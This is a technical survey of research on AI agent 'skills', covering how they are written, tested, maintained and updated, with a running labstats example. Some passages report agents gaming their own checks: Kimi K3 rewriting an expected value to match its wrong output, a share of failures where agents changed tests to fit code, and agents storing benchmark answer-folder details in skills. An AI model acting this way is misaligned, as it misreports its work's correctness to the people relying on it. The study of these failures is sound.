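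The study also shows how a chain of correct steps can give a wrong result. GPT-4.1 used the human-written skills for a nine-step job, from reading a client's investment limits to delivering a portfolio. In the first step, it recorded the limits in a form that the next step could not fully read, so several were lost. The later monitoring steps checked the portfolio against the shortened list and reported no problems. None of the 33 portfolios met the client's actual limits. The experiment used one model and one set of limits, so it cannot show how common such failures are. Skilldo's tests could similarly miss errors, because the model writes them from the skill's draft.

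### When the agent has to find a skill

In the experiments so far, the agent received a skill meant for its task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed this help step by step on 84 SkillsBench tasks. They collected 34,198 public skills and let the agents search them. The figures are pass rates in percent:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
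|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated, with the choice left to the agent | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Found by search, curated skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Found by search, curated skills excluded | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

When the collection contained no skill written for the task, Claude gained three points and the other two models lost a little. Even with only the curated skills available, Claude loaded all of them in just 49% of its runs. *Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark with 79 real skills and 177 tasks, separately scores whether an agent loads a skill when it should, follows the instructions, and respects the skill's limits.

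Liu, Ji and colleagues then tested two ways of having the agents rewrite the skills they had found. In the first, the agent saw the task, tried it, judged its own answer and combined the useful parts into a new skill. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but fell from 38.4% to 37.9% when it did not. Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the curated skills, perhaps because it misjudged which skills were useful.

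In the second method, the agent improved each skill without knowing the task. It made up practice questions and compared its answers with and without the skill. This is closer to writing a skill for future users. The method raised Claude's pass rate by 1.9 points when the collection included the curated skills and lowered it by 1.0 point when it did not. The researchers conclude that rewriting strengthens already relevant material but does not supply missing knowledge. In both methods the agent graded itself, which is a much weaker test than the programmed checks and solutions behind Skill∞.

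*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* also compared published skills with the benchmark's own, on 23 tasks that each came with a single skill. A model ranked the published skills by relevance to each task, and the researchers tested the top five. They then tried another ranking, which divides a task into basic operations and scores how well a skill supports them:

match = (operations fully supported + ½ × partly supported − conflicting) / all operations

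One task was to clean up laboratory results recorded in mixed units. The skill that ranked first for relevance could convert medical units, but only if the user knew which unit each value was in, and the task required the agent to work that out. The second ranking placed a skill for cleaning clinical data above it. This skill gave the normal range for each measurement, which helped the agent recognise values in the wrong unit.

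| Model and harness | No skill | Most relevant published skill | Best match by operations | Benchmark's own skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2 | 42.0 | 46.4 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0 | 40.6 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4 | 14.5 | 20.3 | 18.8 |

The second ranking raised the pass rates by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points, or three to four more passes in 69 runs. The researchers designed this ranking after looking at the same tasks. They did not separate published skills by whether a person or a model had written them, so they compared skills made for a task with skills found for it.

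The study also found that the benchmark's skills raised the average pass rate for all nine combinations of model and harness, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. In an exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skill and ran out of time in all three runs with it. The skill recommended an exact mathematical method, which the agent struggled to get working. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skill, in one case after switching from the exact method to a simpler one. A generated skill that passes its tests with a strong model may therefore fail when a colleague uses it with a weaker one.

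Tasks that need several skills can also fail when each skill is sound but the handover between them goes wrong. On 41 such tasks, the researchers added instructions naming the intermediate files each step should pass to the next. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 52.0% to 58.5% with the same skills. In a task on scanned receipts, the agent could go back to the saved text, correct the extracted amounts and rebuild the final spreadsheet.

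### Source material, testing and human checking

Most of the apparent conflict between the February and October results comes from differences in what the skill's author worked from, how the skill was tested before use, and what role people played.

| Skills | Source material | Testing before use | Human part | Change from no skill, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, self-generated | Model's memory | None | None | −1.3 |
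| Finance study, self-generated | Model's memory | None required | None | +0.5 |
| Skill-α on CL-Bench | Documents | During the writer's training only | None for each skill | +1.8 |
| Skill∞ | Trial runs, tests, reference solutions | Scored tasks | Wrote the benchmark's tasks | +15.2 |
| SkillsBench, curated | Contributors' expertise | Trials with and without the skill | Wrote and reviewed the skills | +16.2 |
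| Finance study, human-written | Developers' expertise | Checked code | Wrote the skills | +16.2 |

The last column compares each kind of skill with its own baseline and does not rank the methods. The studies used different models and tasks, and even two SkillsBench scores may not be comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks, that only 79 of them were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have changed. BenchFlow (2026), which publishes the current version, excludes timed-out runs from its official scores, whereas the original study included them. Models have also improved. The best score with curated skills was 48.7% in February, and Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) put it at 69.8% on 19 November.

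The evidence is most consistent for untested skills written from memory. They brought little or no gain in the original SkillsBench, in Tao and colleagues' repeat with a newer model, and in the main finance experiment. An agent that writes a skill without opening the documentation will probably gain little from it.

Testing appears to help a great deal, but Skill∞ does not isolate its effect. The meta agent learned from the tests and reference solutions both whether a skill worked and how to do the task. Skill-α is better controlled because the documents stayed the same while the training changed, but it shows the value of training a writer on the effects of its edits, not of testing a finished skill.

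The effect of human checking is still unknown. The human-written skills differed from the generated ones in source, testing and author all at once, and none of these experiments compared a generated skill before and after an expert corrected it. Expert correction is the step most likely to catch an unsuitable default such as the one in labstats, and a researcher could correct an existing skill in an afternoon.

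No study here compares documentation-based skills with human-written ones on the same scientific library. None compares skills that the same model wrote from memory and from the manual, using the same tasks for both. ScienceCUA comes closest to separating the effect of documentation from that of testing, since its team measured the skills before and after practice, but it did not include human-written skills. The studies also don't compare skills that have passed only execution tests with skills that have also passed reference-value tests.

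Kassis and colleagues say that a fair experiment should change only the installed skills, keeping the agent, model, tools and tasks the same, and should take its answer key from published conventions in the field instead of the text of the skill. The four risk labels in the finance study show why the answer key matters. Comparing every combination of two sources (memory and documentation), two levels of testing, and expert review or none would require eight versions of each generated skill, plus a human-written skill and a run with no skill for comparison.

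## What automated tests can and cannot establish

Logic alone is enough to determine part of what a test can detect. Experiments from 2026 measured how often model-written code is wrong even though it runs or passes model-written tests.

### Seven checks, ranked

The author of a skill can choose from at least seven kinds of check. This table ranks them roughly by how much a pass establishes:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
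|---|---|---|
| The code imports | The library is installed and the imported names exist | Wrong arguments |
| The code runs | The library accepts the call for that input | Any wrong result |
| The output has the right form | The result is, say, a positive number | A wrong number |
| The code reproduces the documentation's examples | The code agrees with the manual on the manual's own cases | Defaults that don't suit the user's problem |
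| The output matches independent reference values | The answer is right for those inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| The output keeps known mathematical properties | Results behave sensibly over many inputs | A wrong formula with the same properties |
| The skill helps an agent on unseen tasks | Instructions and code work together on new problems | Whatever the scoring leaves out |

An agent can run the first four checks in seconds using only the library and its manual. The last three require knowledge from other sources. SkillFoundry's tests mostly belong in the second and third rows. Only a comparison of the fifth kind revealed the missing scDRS filter.

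Quick automated checks are worth running every time because they catch many errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models, and running the code reveals errors of this kind. Once a test exists, the agent can also repeat it after every edit with little effort.

Error messages give an agent only limited help in repairing code. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), models wrote solvers for quantum problems and revised them after each run. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. As models became more capable, the main obstacle shifted from getting the code to run to getting the science right.

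### Code that runs and solves the wrong problem

In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors remain in code that runs. They used MOOSE, a program that simulates physical processes such as heat flow. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equations to solve and the conditions at the object's edges. A file can therefore run but describe the wrong problem, for example by letting a substance escape through a wall that should be sealed.

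The researchers wrote 220 requests in ordinary technical language and had an expert write the correct input for each. Three models then produced an input from each request in a single attempt. Among the inputs that ran, 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 59% of GPT-5.4's and 60% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's described a different problem from the expert's input.

These differences usually changed the solution. The researchers compared solutions for a subset of 98 requests. Among the 63 inputs that differed from the expert's, 56 gave a solution that was off by more than 1%, and the median error was nearly twice the size of the correct solution. Among the 48 inputs that matched the expert's on every check, 6 gave a solution that was off by more than 1%.

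Newer models did not reliably do better. In a second experiment, where each model first wrote down the problem it intended to solve, 68% of GPT-6 Sol's runnable inputs were wrong, compared with 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off, so these rates may overstate the problem for an agent that reasons longer and revises its work. They still show that a successful run proves little in this kind of task.

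### An update to labstats

Suppose labstats 2 changes the default ddof from 0 to 1, and a laboratory uses the saved skill to describe a set of three reference weights of 2, 4 and 6 grams. The weights are the whole set, not a sample, so the right divisor is 3.

The script correctly gives 1.63 with labstats 1.4.2, but with labstats 2 it divides by 2 and gives 2.00. The skill hasn't changed, and the script prints no warning.

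| Check, run with labstats 2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Import the spread function | Pass |
| Run the script on a CSV file | Pass |
| Confirm that the output is a positive number | Pass |
| Repeat the new manual's example, which now shows 2.0 | Pass |
| Repeat the old manual's example, with its saved output of 1.63 | Fail |
| Compare with 1.63, worked out by hand | Fail |
| Confirm that doubling every reading doubles the spread | Pass |
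| Confirm that listing every reading twice leaves the spread unchanged | Fail |
| Have an agent do a new task, scored on whether the report looks complete | Pass |
| Have an agent do a new task, scored against the right number | Fail |

In the seventh and eighth rows, whether the test can distinguish the two divisors depends on the property chosen. Doubling each reading doubles the result with either divisor. Listing every reading twice leaves the result at 1.63 when ddof is 0 but changes it from 2.00 to 1.79 when ddof is 1. Someone has to understand both formulas to think of the second test.

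Whether 2.00 is wrong depends on the question. For the researcher who weighed one sample three times, 2.00 is the usual estimate, so the update would repair the skill by accident. The old manual's example would still fail, because it detects changes in the number, not mistakes. Only a reference value worked out for the researcher's own question can show which result is right. The skill's author could also avoid the problem by stating the divisor in the script, as in `spread(values, ddof=0)`.

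Version 0.22 of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, changed the default value of a parameter called gamma. Programs that relied on the old default kept running but behaved differently, according to the literature review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026). *Who Broke Me?* (2026) reports that an earlier study found changed defaults in scikit-learn affected 35% of the projects it analysed.

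*Who Broke Me?* also describes GILESI, a tool that doesn't require known correct outputs. It records the inputs and outputs of every library call while a project's tests run, then compares them between the old and new versions. For labstats, it would report that 1.63 had become 2.00, and a person would have to decide which is right. It can detect such a change only if a test makes the call.

### How much a run of passing tests proves

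Let p be the share of real tasks on which a skill fails. If an author draws n tests independently from real use, the chance that the skill passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
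|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A skill that fails on 26% of tasks would still pass all ten tests about one time in 20. This does not mean that a skill that passes all ten fails on 26% of tasks. For a larger number of tests, n, the failure rate that would still give a one-in-20 chance of passing them all is approximately 3 divided by n.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment that can be used to check the formula. Agents wrote 69 programs to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from one specification taken from a well-known 1986 experiment with human programmers. Of these, 48 passed all 200 random tests, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million more random cases. The worst program failed on 1.05%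 of them and 27 never failed, so all 48 stayed within the limit.

The formula worked because the 200 tests and the million cases came from the same random source, and because a separate reference program supplied the right answers. Tests for a skill rarely meet these conditions. A test author tends to pick tidy inputs, such as three whole numbers, while real files contain missing values and mixed units. Repeating a test adds no evidence if the script always gives the same output for the same input.

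Repairing a script in response to test results also violates the conditions. If an agent edits a script until it passes ten tests, those passes are partly a result of the editing. Only tests that the agent first runs after its last edit count towards n.

### One misreading in both the code and the test

The formula also assumes that a test fails when the answer is wrong. A model that misunderstands the manual may put the same mistake in both the script and the test's expected result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has misread what ddof means, and that if it has, it would repeat the mistake in every test. Three hundred passing tests would then leave the chance of a misreading at 10% or higher, because a skill with that mistake would pass them all.

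Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect on short Python tasks with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs the models had written, then had the models write tests both in the same conversation as the faulty code and in a new conversation with only the task description. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

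Tests written from the description alone found 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. A model that saw both the code and the description did barely better than with the code alone, so it seems to have relied mainly on the code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help.

Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so line coverage, a common measure of test quality, does not explain why one set found more faults. In many cases, the tests written without the code triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than those written after it, yet they found more faults. This is probably because the tests written after the code reached the fault but listed the faulty output as correct. The better method still missed three quarters of the faults in the study. Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately kept faults that are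 hard to find, so tests would catch a larger share of ordinary ones.

The same thing happens in scientific code with much stronger models. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. The agents could run their code, test it and revise it before submitting. Of 926 completed submissions from six models, 249 were wrong, or 27%. The researchers used language models to classify what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks, and a submission could fall into several categories:

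| Problem with the agent's checks | Share of the 249 wrong submissions |
|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| Shared an error or untested assumption with the code | 28.5% |
| Changed the test, or explained the result away, to fit the code | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% |
| Used a test too loose to catch a real error | 4.4% |

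Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. Its own tests passed, but four of the five independent checks failed. In another task, it replaced the correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. The classification of borderline cases is uncertain, since the three judging models agreed fully on only 104 of the 249 cases.

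More tests from the same model add little if they share its errors. If each pair of n estimates has errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same small model to questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. At that correlation, 30 answers give only as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The figure does not carry over to writing test cases for a script, which is a different task, but the calculation shows how little repetition adds when answers are highly correlated.

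Switching to another model helps only partly. In that study, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.591. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

Ron and colleagues found that programs written by different developers and in different languages shared errors. If the 48 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of the million cases, but they did so on 429. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

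Taking the majority answer from three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for single programs to 131 across every possible group of three. Voting removes a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

### A separate tester

One response to shared errors is to have an agent write the tests without seeing the code. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to skills. One agent writes a skill and uses it on a task. A verifier, which is the same model in a separate session, sees the task, its input files and the output, but not the skill or the first agent's reasoning. The verifier writes tests, and when one fails, it suggests a cause and a correction.

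Once the skill passes all the verifier's tests, the system runs the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only "pass" or "fail". If the skill fails, the verifier has to write harder tests without any information about what went wrong. The system can run the hidden tests up to five times per task.

With Claude Opus 4.6 on 85 SkillsBench tasks, the pass rates were:

| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
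| No skill | 30.6% |
| CoEvoSkills without the verifier | 41.1% |
| Background documents only | 42.4% |
| Human-written skills | 53.5% |
| Full CoEvoSkills | 71.1% |

The version without the verifier also had up to five attempts at the hidden tests, so the 30-point gap is good evidence that the verifier's explanations help, although it comes from a single run of that version. The comparison with human-written skills is less fair because the hidden tests that guided the revisions also scored the finished skills, on the same tasks. The 71.1% therefore does not measure how well the skills work on unseen tasks, which is the last check in the ranking.

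The verifier was poor at determining when a skill was finished. The system ran the hidden tests an average of 2.4 times per task, each time after the skill had passed every check the verifier could generate, and 75 of the 85 tasks eventually passed. The skill therefore failed a hidden test in roughly six out of ten of those runs.

One task was to find a planet's orbital period from the dimming of its star. The skill passed all 15 of the verifier's tests and three of the four hidden tests. The verifier accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate, while the hidden test that the skill failed required five correct decimal places. A later version of the skill used a better method and found a period of 3.24156 days. The verifier, still using the cruder method, got 3.24158 and reported the more accurate answer as an error.

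Hamdi and colleagues also tried a separate tester, with two different models. The tester could run the coder's program but not read it, kept its tests from one version to the next, and alone decided when to submit. In one task, on a rubber-like material, the coder's first version matched an exact solution almost perfectly. The tester tried other loads and shapes and found errors that led to two corrections.

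With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance that all three attempts would succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% and 79.4% for the two models working alone. The models working alone could not run their code, so the separate tester does not explain the whole gain. Across both role assignments, the tester approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

A model that writes correct code does not necessarily write good tests. Of the 15 models in the study, Fable wrote correct code most often, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's.

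It is not clear whether a fresh session or a different model matters more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which covers 900 review sessions, the same model in a fresh session did best on code, and a different model did best on documents. Together, one review of each kind found 56.7% of the known errors, a larger share than two fresh-session reviews by the same model found. A skill contains both code and text, so its author might reasonably use both kinds of review.

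### Checking code against a written specification

A test runs code on particular inputs, but a program can sometimes compare the code itself with a statement of what it should do. Song and colleagues built a checker for MOOSE that reads the equations from an input file and compares them, term by term, with the intended ones. When they rewrote correct files without changing the physics, the checker accepted all 962 of them. When they changed the physics, it flagged 1,286 of 1,313 files and neither flagged nor accepted the other 27.

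This checker is far more reliable than a model's own tests, but it needs a correct statement of the problem. Song and colleagues had models write that statement from the request, then use the checker's report to repair their files. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna produced worse files this way than by reviewing their own work. In most cases where GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse, the model had edited it to fit a misreading of the request. When the researchers corrected the statements, the checker's report became more useful than self-review for all three models.

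VeriGuard, a system from Google, goes as far as mathematical proof, although it addresses safety and not scientific correctness. In Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a user states a rule in plain words, such as that an agent must not email anyone outside the company. A model turns the rule into a short Python function, the policy, which decides whether to allow an action. The model also writes formal conditions for the policy. After ordinary tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

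```
{conditions before}  policy  {conditions after}
```

A proof of the policy shows that whenever the preconditions hold, the policy will finish and the postconditions will then hold. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the policy. Once the policy is ready, it screens each action before the agent carries it out.

On a benchmark of attacks against agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero. The agents completed 63.3% of their proper tasks, compared with 42.1% without a defence. Asking a model whether each action broke the rules also stopped every attack, but the agents then completed only 40.2% of their tasks. The researchers also added VeriGuard's parts one by one, and the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof, so this benchmark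 cannot measure how much the proof contributes to blocking attacks.

Because a model wrote the formal conditions, a user still has to confirm that they express the rule, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also does not cover the step in which a model extracts the details of each action to check against the policy. For a skill, the method looks better suited to checking a rule about which folders a script may change than to checking the choice of a statistic. For example, a proof that spread divides by n − ddof would hold for both versions of labstats.

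The source of a specification can also be wrong. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that wrote simulation code from a published paper. An equation in that published paper was missing a term, and the agent left it out too. Critical human review and extensive testing revealed the omission, which automated checks alone had not caught. A skill written from documentation inherits gaps in the documentation in the same way.

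### Chains of skills

A researcher may use one skill to read a file, another to clean the data, and others to fit a model, test it and draw a graph. If each of the five skills is right 95% of the time, errors occur independently, and any error spoils the result, the chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A chain of ten such skills would be right about 60% of the time. For a chain of five to be right 95% of the time, each skill has to be right about 99% of the time.

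Real chains can do better or worse than this. If the same difficult files cause several skills to fail, the failures overlap and spoil fewer results in total. But information can get lost between two skills that each work properly, as happened to the investment limits in Bek and colleagues' finance study. Separate tests of each skill would miss that, while a test of the whole chain also covers the handovers. By the earlier formula, correct results on all of 59 independent, realistic tasks would put the chain's failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but someone has to know the right answer to each task.

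## Studies of skills as agents rewrite them and libraries change

A skill that passes every test when an agent saves it can still fail later in two ways. The library may change while the skill stays the same, as in the labstats update, or an agent may edit the skill and remove something that made it work. Fixing the first problem risks causing the second, because an agent has to edit a skill to update it for a new release.

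Most skills get little upkeep. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 84,200 skills in public GitHub repositories and found that frequent editing was limited to a small group, mostly complex skills tied to a particular project. The sample left out skills with three or fewer recorded changes, so ordinary skills probably get even less attention than the study suggests. Developers mainly added or refined instructions and seldom worked on steps for checking results or recovering from errors. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined edits to 444 skill files and found that people added more than they removed, so skills tend to grow.

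### Updating skills for a new release

*Repo2Skill-Evo* tested whether agents can keep skills current. It covered 105 releases of 57 software projects, mostly AI tools. For each release, an agent had 50 turns to update a set of skills that an expert had checked against the old version. The agent also received the full list of code changes. The researchers had already identified the lines in each skill set that the release made wrong, and half of the sets had 92 or more.

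The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of outdated lines that the agent removed or changed. Precision is the share of the agent's changes that affected outdated lines. F1 is high only if both are high:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average F1 of the six models, 69.7%. GPT-5.4 caught more of the outdated lines, 74.6%, but its precision was only 55.7% because it also changed many lines that were still valid. MiniMax-M2.5 caught 22.6% of the outdated lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to edit raised the average F1 from 32.8% to only 45.0%, so they also had trouble choosing the right lines within a file.

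Newer models would probably do better. But the score counts an outdated line as fixed if the agent changed it, even if the new text is wrong, and the researchers didn't test the updated skills on tasks. They also chose releases known to break skills, so the results don't show how often releases typically break them.

### Thirty rounds of rewriting

An agent can also damage an up-to-date skill by rewriting it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models expert-written skills and asked them to find problems and improve the text. Each model received only the skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, with no task to try and no score. It rewrote each skill thirty times, each time starting from the previous version. The same model then used the rewritten skills on 87 SkillsBench tasks, 760 logic questions and 1,100 medical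 calculations.

The first rewrite lowered the average SkillsBench pass rate by 7.1 points. The loss reached 10.9 points after five rewrites and 14.6 after thirty. By then, all six models did worse than with the original skills on all three benchmarks. The rewritten skills were no better than having no skill on the logic questions, and slightly worse on the medical calculations.

To find out what had gone missing, the researchers had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic. They split every expert skill into items, such as a list entry, a paragraph or a block of code, and had a model check which items also appeared in the ten. Items that appeared in none of them were unfamiliar, meaning the model would rarely write them unprompted. After thirty rounds, only 23.1% of the unfamiliar items survived, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten. Of the unfamiliar items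 that the models lost in the first SkillsBench rewrite, only 6% were present after the last.

The researchers then put lost items back into the final versions. The figures are average pass rates in percent:

| Version of the skills | SkillsBench | Logic | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Familiar items restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
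| Unfamiliar items restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the unfamiliar items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the familiar ones. The models had dropped more of the unfamiliar items, so restoring them may have helped more only because it added more text. A second experiment with two of the models avoided this problem by deleting equal numbers of words from the original skills. Deleting unfamiliar items lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting familiar ones raised it by 0.6.

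Documentation-based skills for obscure libraries are probably at least as vulnerable to rewriting as the expert skills in this study. Their most useful lines are details the agent found in the manual and would not have written from memory, such as the setting that turns on the filter in scDRS. An agent that later tidies the skill without the manual may cut those lines.

But thirty blind rewrites are an extreme case. The instructions also set a target length, so a model that added material may have had to cut something else, whereas the edits in *From Registry to Repository* mostly made skills longer. The rewrites changed only the skills' text, not their scripts. Still, some agents do edit skills without testing them. Guo and colleagues note that Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, does this by default.

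The researchers also tried leaving the text as it was, but tagging the unfamiliar items and adding an instruction for the agent to follow them exactly. This raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points across the six models, with gains from 1.1 to 12.6 points. Someone writing a scientific skill could do the same by hand for the two or three settings that matter most.

### Agents that keep their own skills

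In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), repeated revision improved skills mainly when the feedback came from outside the agent. Agents that judged their own work gained nothing from extra rounds of revision.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) arranged 100 tasks in sequence in each of five fields, including finance, law and healthcare, so that later tasks could draw on earlier ones. After each task, the agent received outside feedback in the form of a score and comments, and could write a new skill or revise an old one. The researchers compared this with starting fresh on every task.

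Working through the tasks in sequence raised the score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks with valid output in both conditions. The average gain was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agents kept their earlier conversations and feedback as well as their skills. In a further test with two models and three fields, agents that kept only the context and feedback did just as well:

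| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Context and feedback | 0.585 |
| Context, feedback and skills | 0.582 |

Skills raised the score in five of six comparisons on tasks that required an exact answer. On open-ended tasks, agents without skills did better in five of six, perhaps because skills tied agents to earlier solutions. The agents also saved some information about the test rather than the subject. For example, a medical skill written by Claude Opus 4.7 specifies the folder for the benchmark's answer files and mentions that a model may grade the answer.

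The experiment didn't test agents that had the skills but lacked the earlier context, which is the usual situation when a colleague's agent loads a skill. It shows that skills add little for an agent that remembers the work behind them, but not how much they help an agent without that memory.

In a comment on *ContinualSkillBench*, the researchers say that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining skills, partly because of the quality of the skills. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and seldom reused them. Many were narrow, such as one that only filters trading data by date. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. One of these explains how to match a financial question to the right row, year and unit in a table, and lists common mistakes. A model rated GPT-5.3-Codex's skills 7.94 on average and GPT-4o's 5.68.

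This explanation is plausible, but the scores only partly support it. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 0.098 on average and GPT-4o 0.077, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best average score without any history, gained 0.058. Opus was also the only model whose score fell in any field, with a slight drop in mathematics. A strong model may have less left to learn from earlier tasks, even if its skills are good.

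### SkillOps: maintaining a whole collection

A growing collection also has problems that no single skill reveals, such as duplicates that crowd out better skills in a search. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, treat the collection as software that needs regular maintenance. Their system gives each skill five ratings between 0 and 1:

- Utility (U) is the share of recent uses that succeeded.
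- Redundancy (R) measures how many near-copies the skill has.
- Compatibility (C) is the share of its connections to other skills where the output of one fits the input of the next.
- Failure risk (F) is the share of runs that failed.
- Validation gap (G) is 1 if the skill has no check on its result and 0 if it has one.

With equal weights, the health of a skill is:

```
health = (U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)) / 5
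```

SkillOps then merges duplicates, repairs skills that often fail, and retires duplicates that are rarely useful. It also adds missing checks, as well as converters where one skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input.

Suppose the labstats skill always runs, has no duplicates and fits the skills around it, but has no check on its final number. Its health is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8. After the update to labstats 2, the script still runs and its health stays at 0.8, although its answer has changed. SkillOps would detect the missing check, but the tested version can add one only by copying it from a matching skill. It also repairs missing files by copying them from a duplicate, and its repairs do not use the library's new documentation.

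The team tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where a plan passed only if it matched the reference steps exactly. With 200 skills, SkillOps solved 79.5% of the tasks and the best rival solved 70.6%. This lead is weak evidence about maintenance, because SkillOps also plans the tasks. In a follow-up on 185 tasks, the same rival also solved 79.5% when given the task details in structured form. Without its maintenance stage, SkillOps solved 71.9%.

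Giving the cleaned-up collection to other agents is a fairer test of the maintenance, and seven of them gained between 0 and 2.9 points. The skills came from SkillsBench, so it is unclear how much they could help with household chores. The larger collections also contained many copies that the team had deliberately damaged. But the system is cheap to run, and removing duplicates and flagging missing checks would suit a laboratory's collection too.

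### Remedies for version drift

The simplest remedy is to record the library version and have the script compare it with the installed one. The labstats header already names version 1.4.2, but a note in the header doesn't stop the script from running with another version. A few lines at the top of the script do:

```python
import sys
from importlib.metadata import version

if version("labstats") != "1.4.2":
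    sys.exit("Tested only with labstats 1.4.2. Rerun the tests first.")
```

This turns a possible silent error into an obvious one. A laboratory can also keep labstats 1.4.2 installed for a long project, but it will then miss later corrections to the library.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, found that simple checks of version numbers, web addresses and similar details gave false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. Their system, SkillGuard, first has a model decide which details the skill depends on, such as a version number in an installation command but not the same number in a comment. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases without relevant changes and, with the best model, caught 76% of known changes.

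SkillGuard's alarms also made repairs easier. A model repaired 10% of the skills in one round when told only that a skill was out of date, and 78% when told which assumption had failed. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one did not, which is a weaker check than testing the result.

SkillGuard would probably miss the change in labstats, because the skill never mentions a divisor. The cruder version check would catch it. For a laboratory with a dozen skills, a false alarm only means rerunning the tests, so the version check is the better choice. Someone with hundreds of skills has more reason to filter the alarms.

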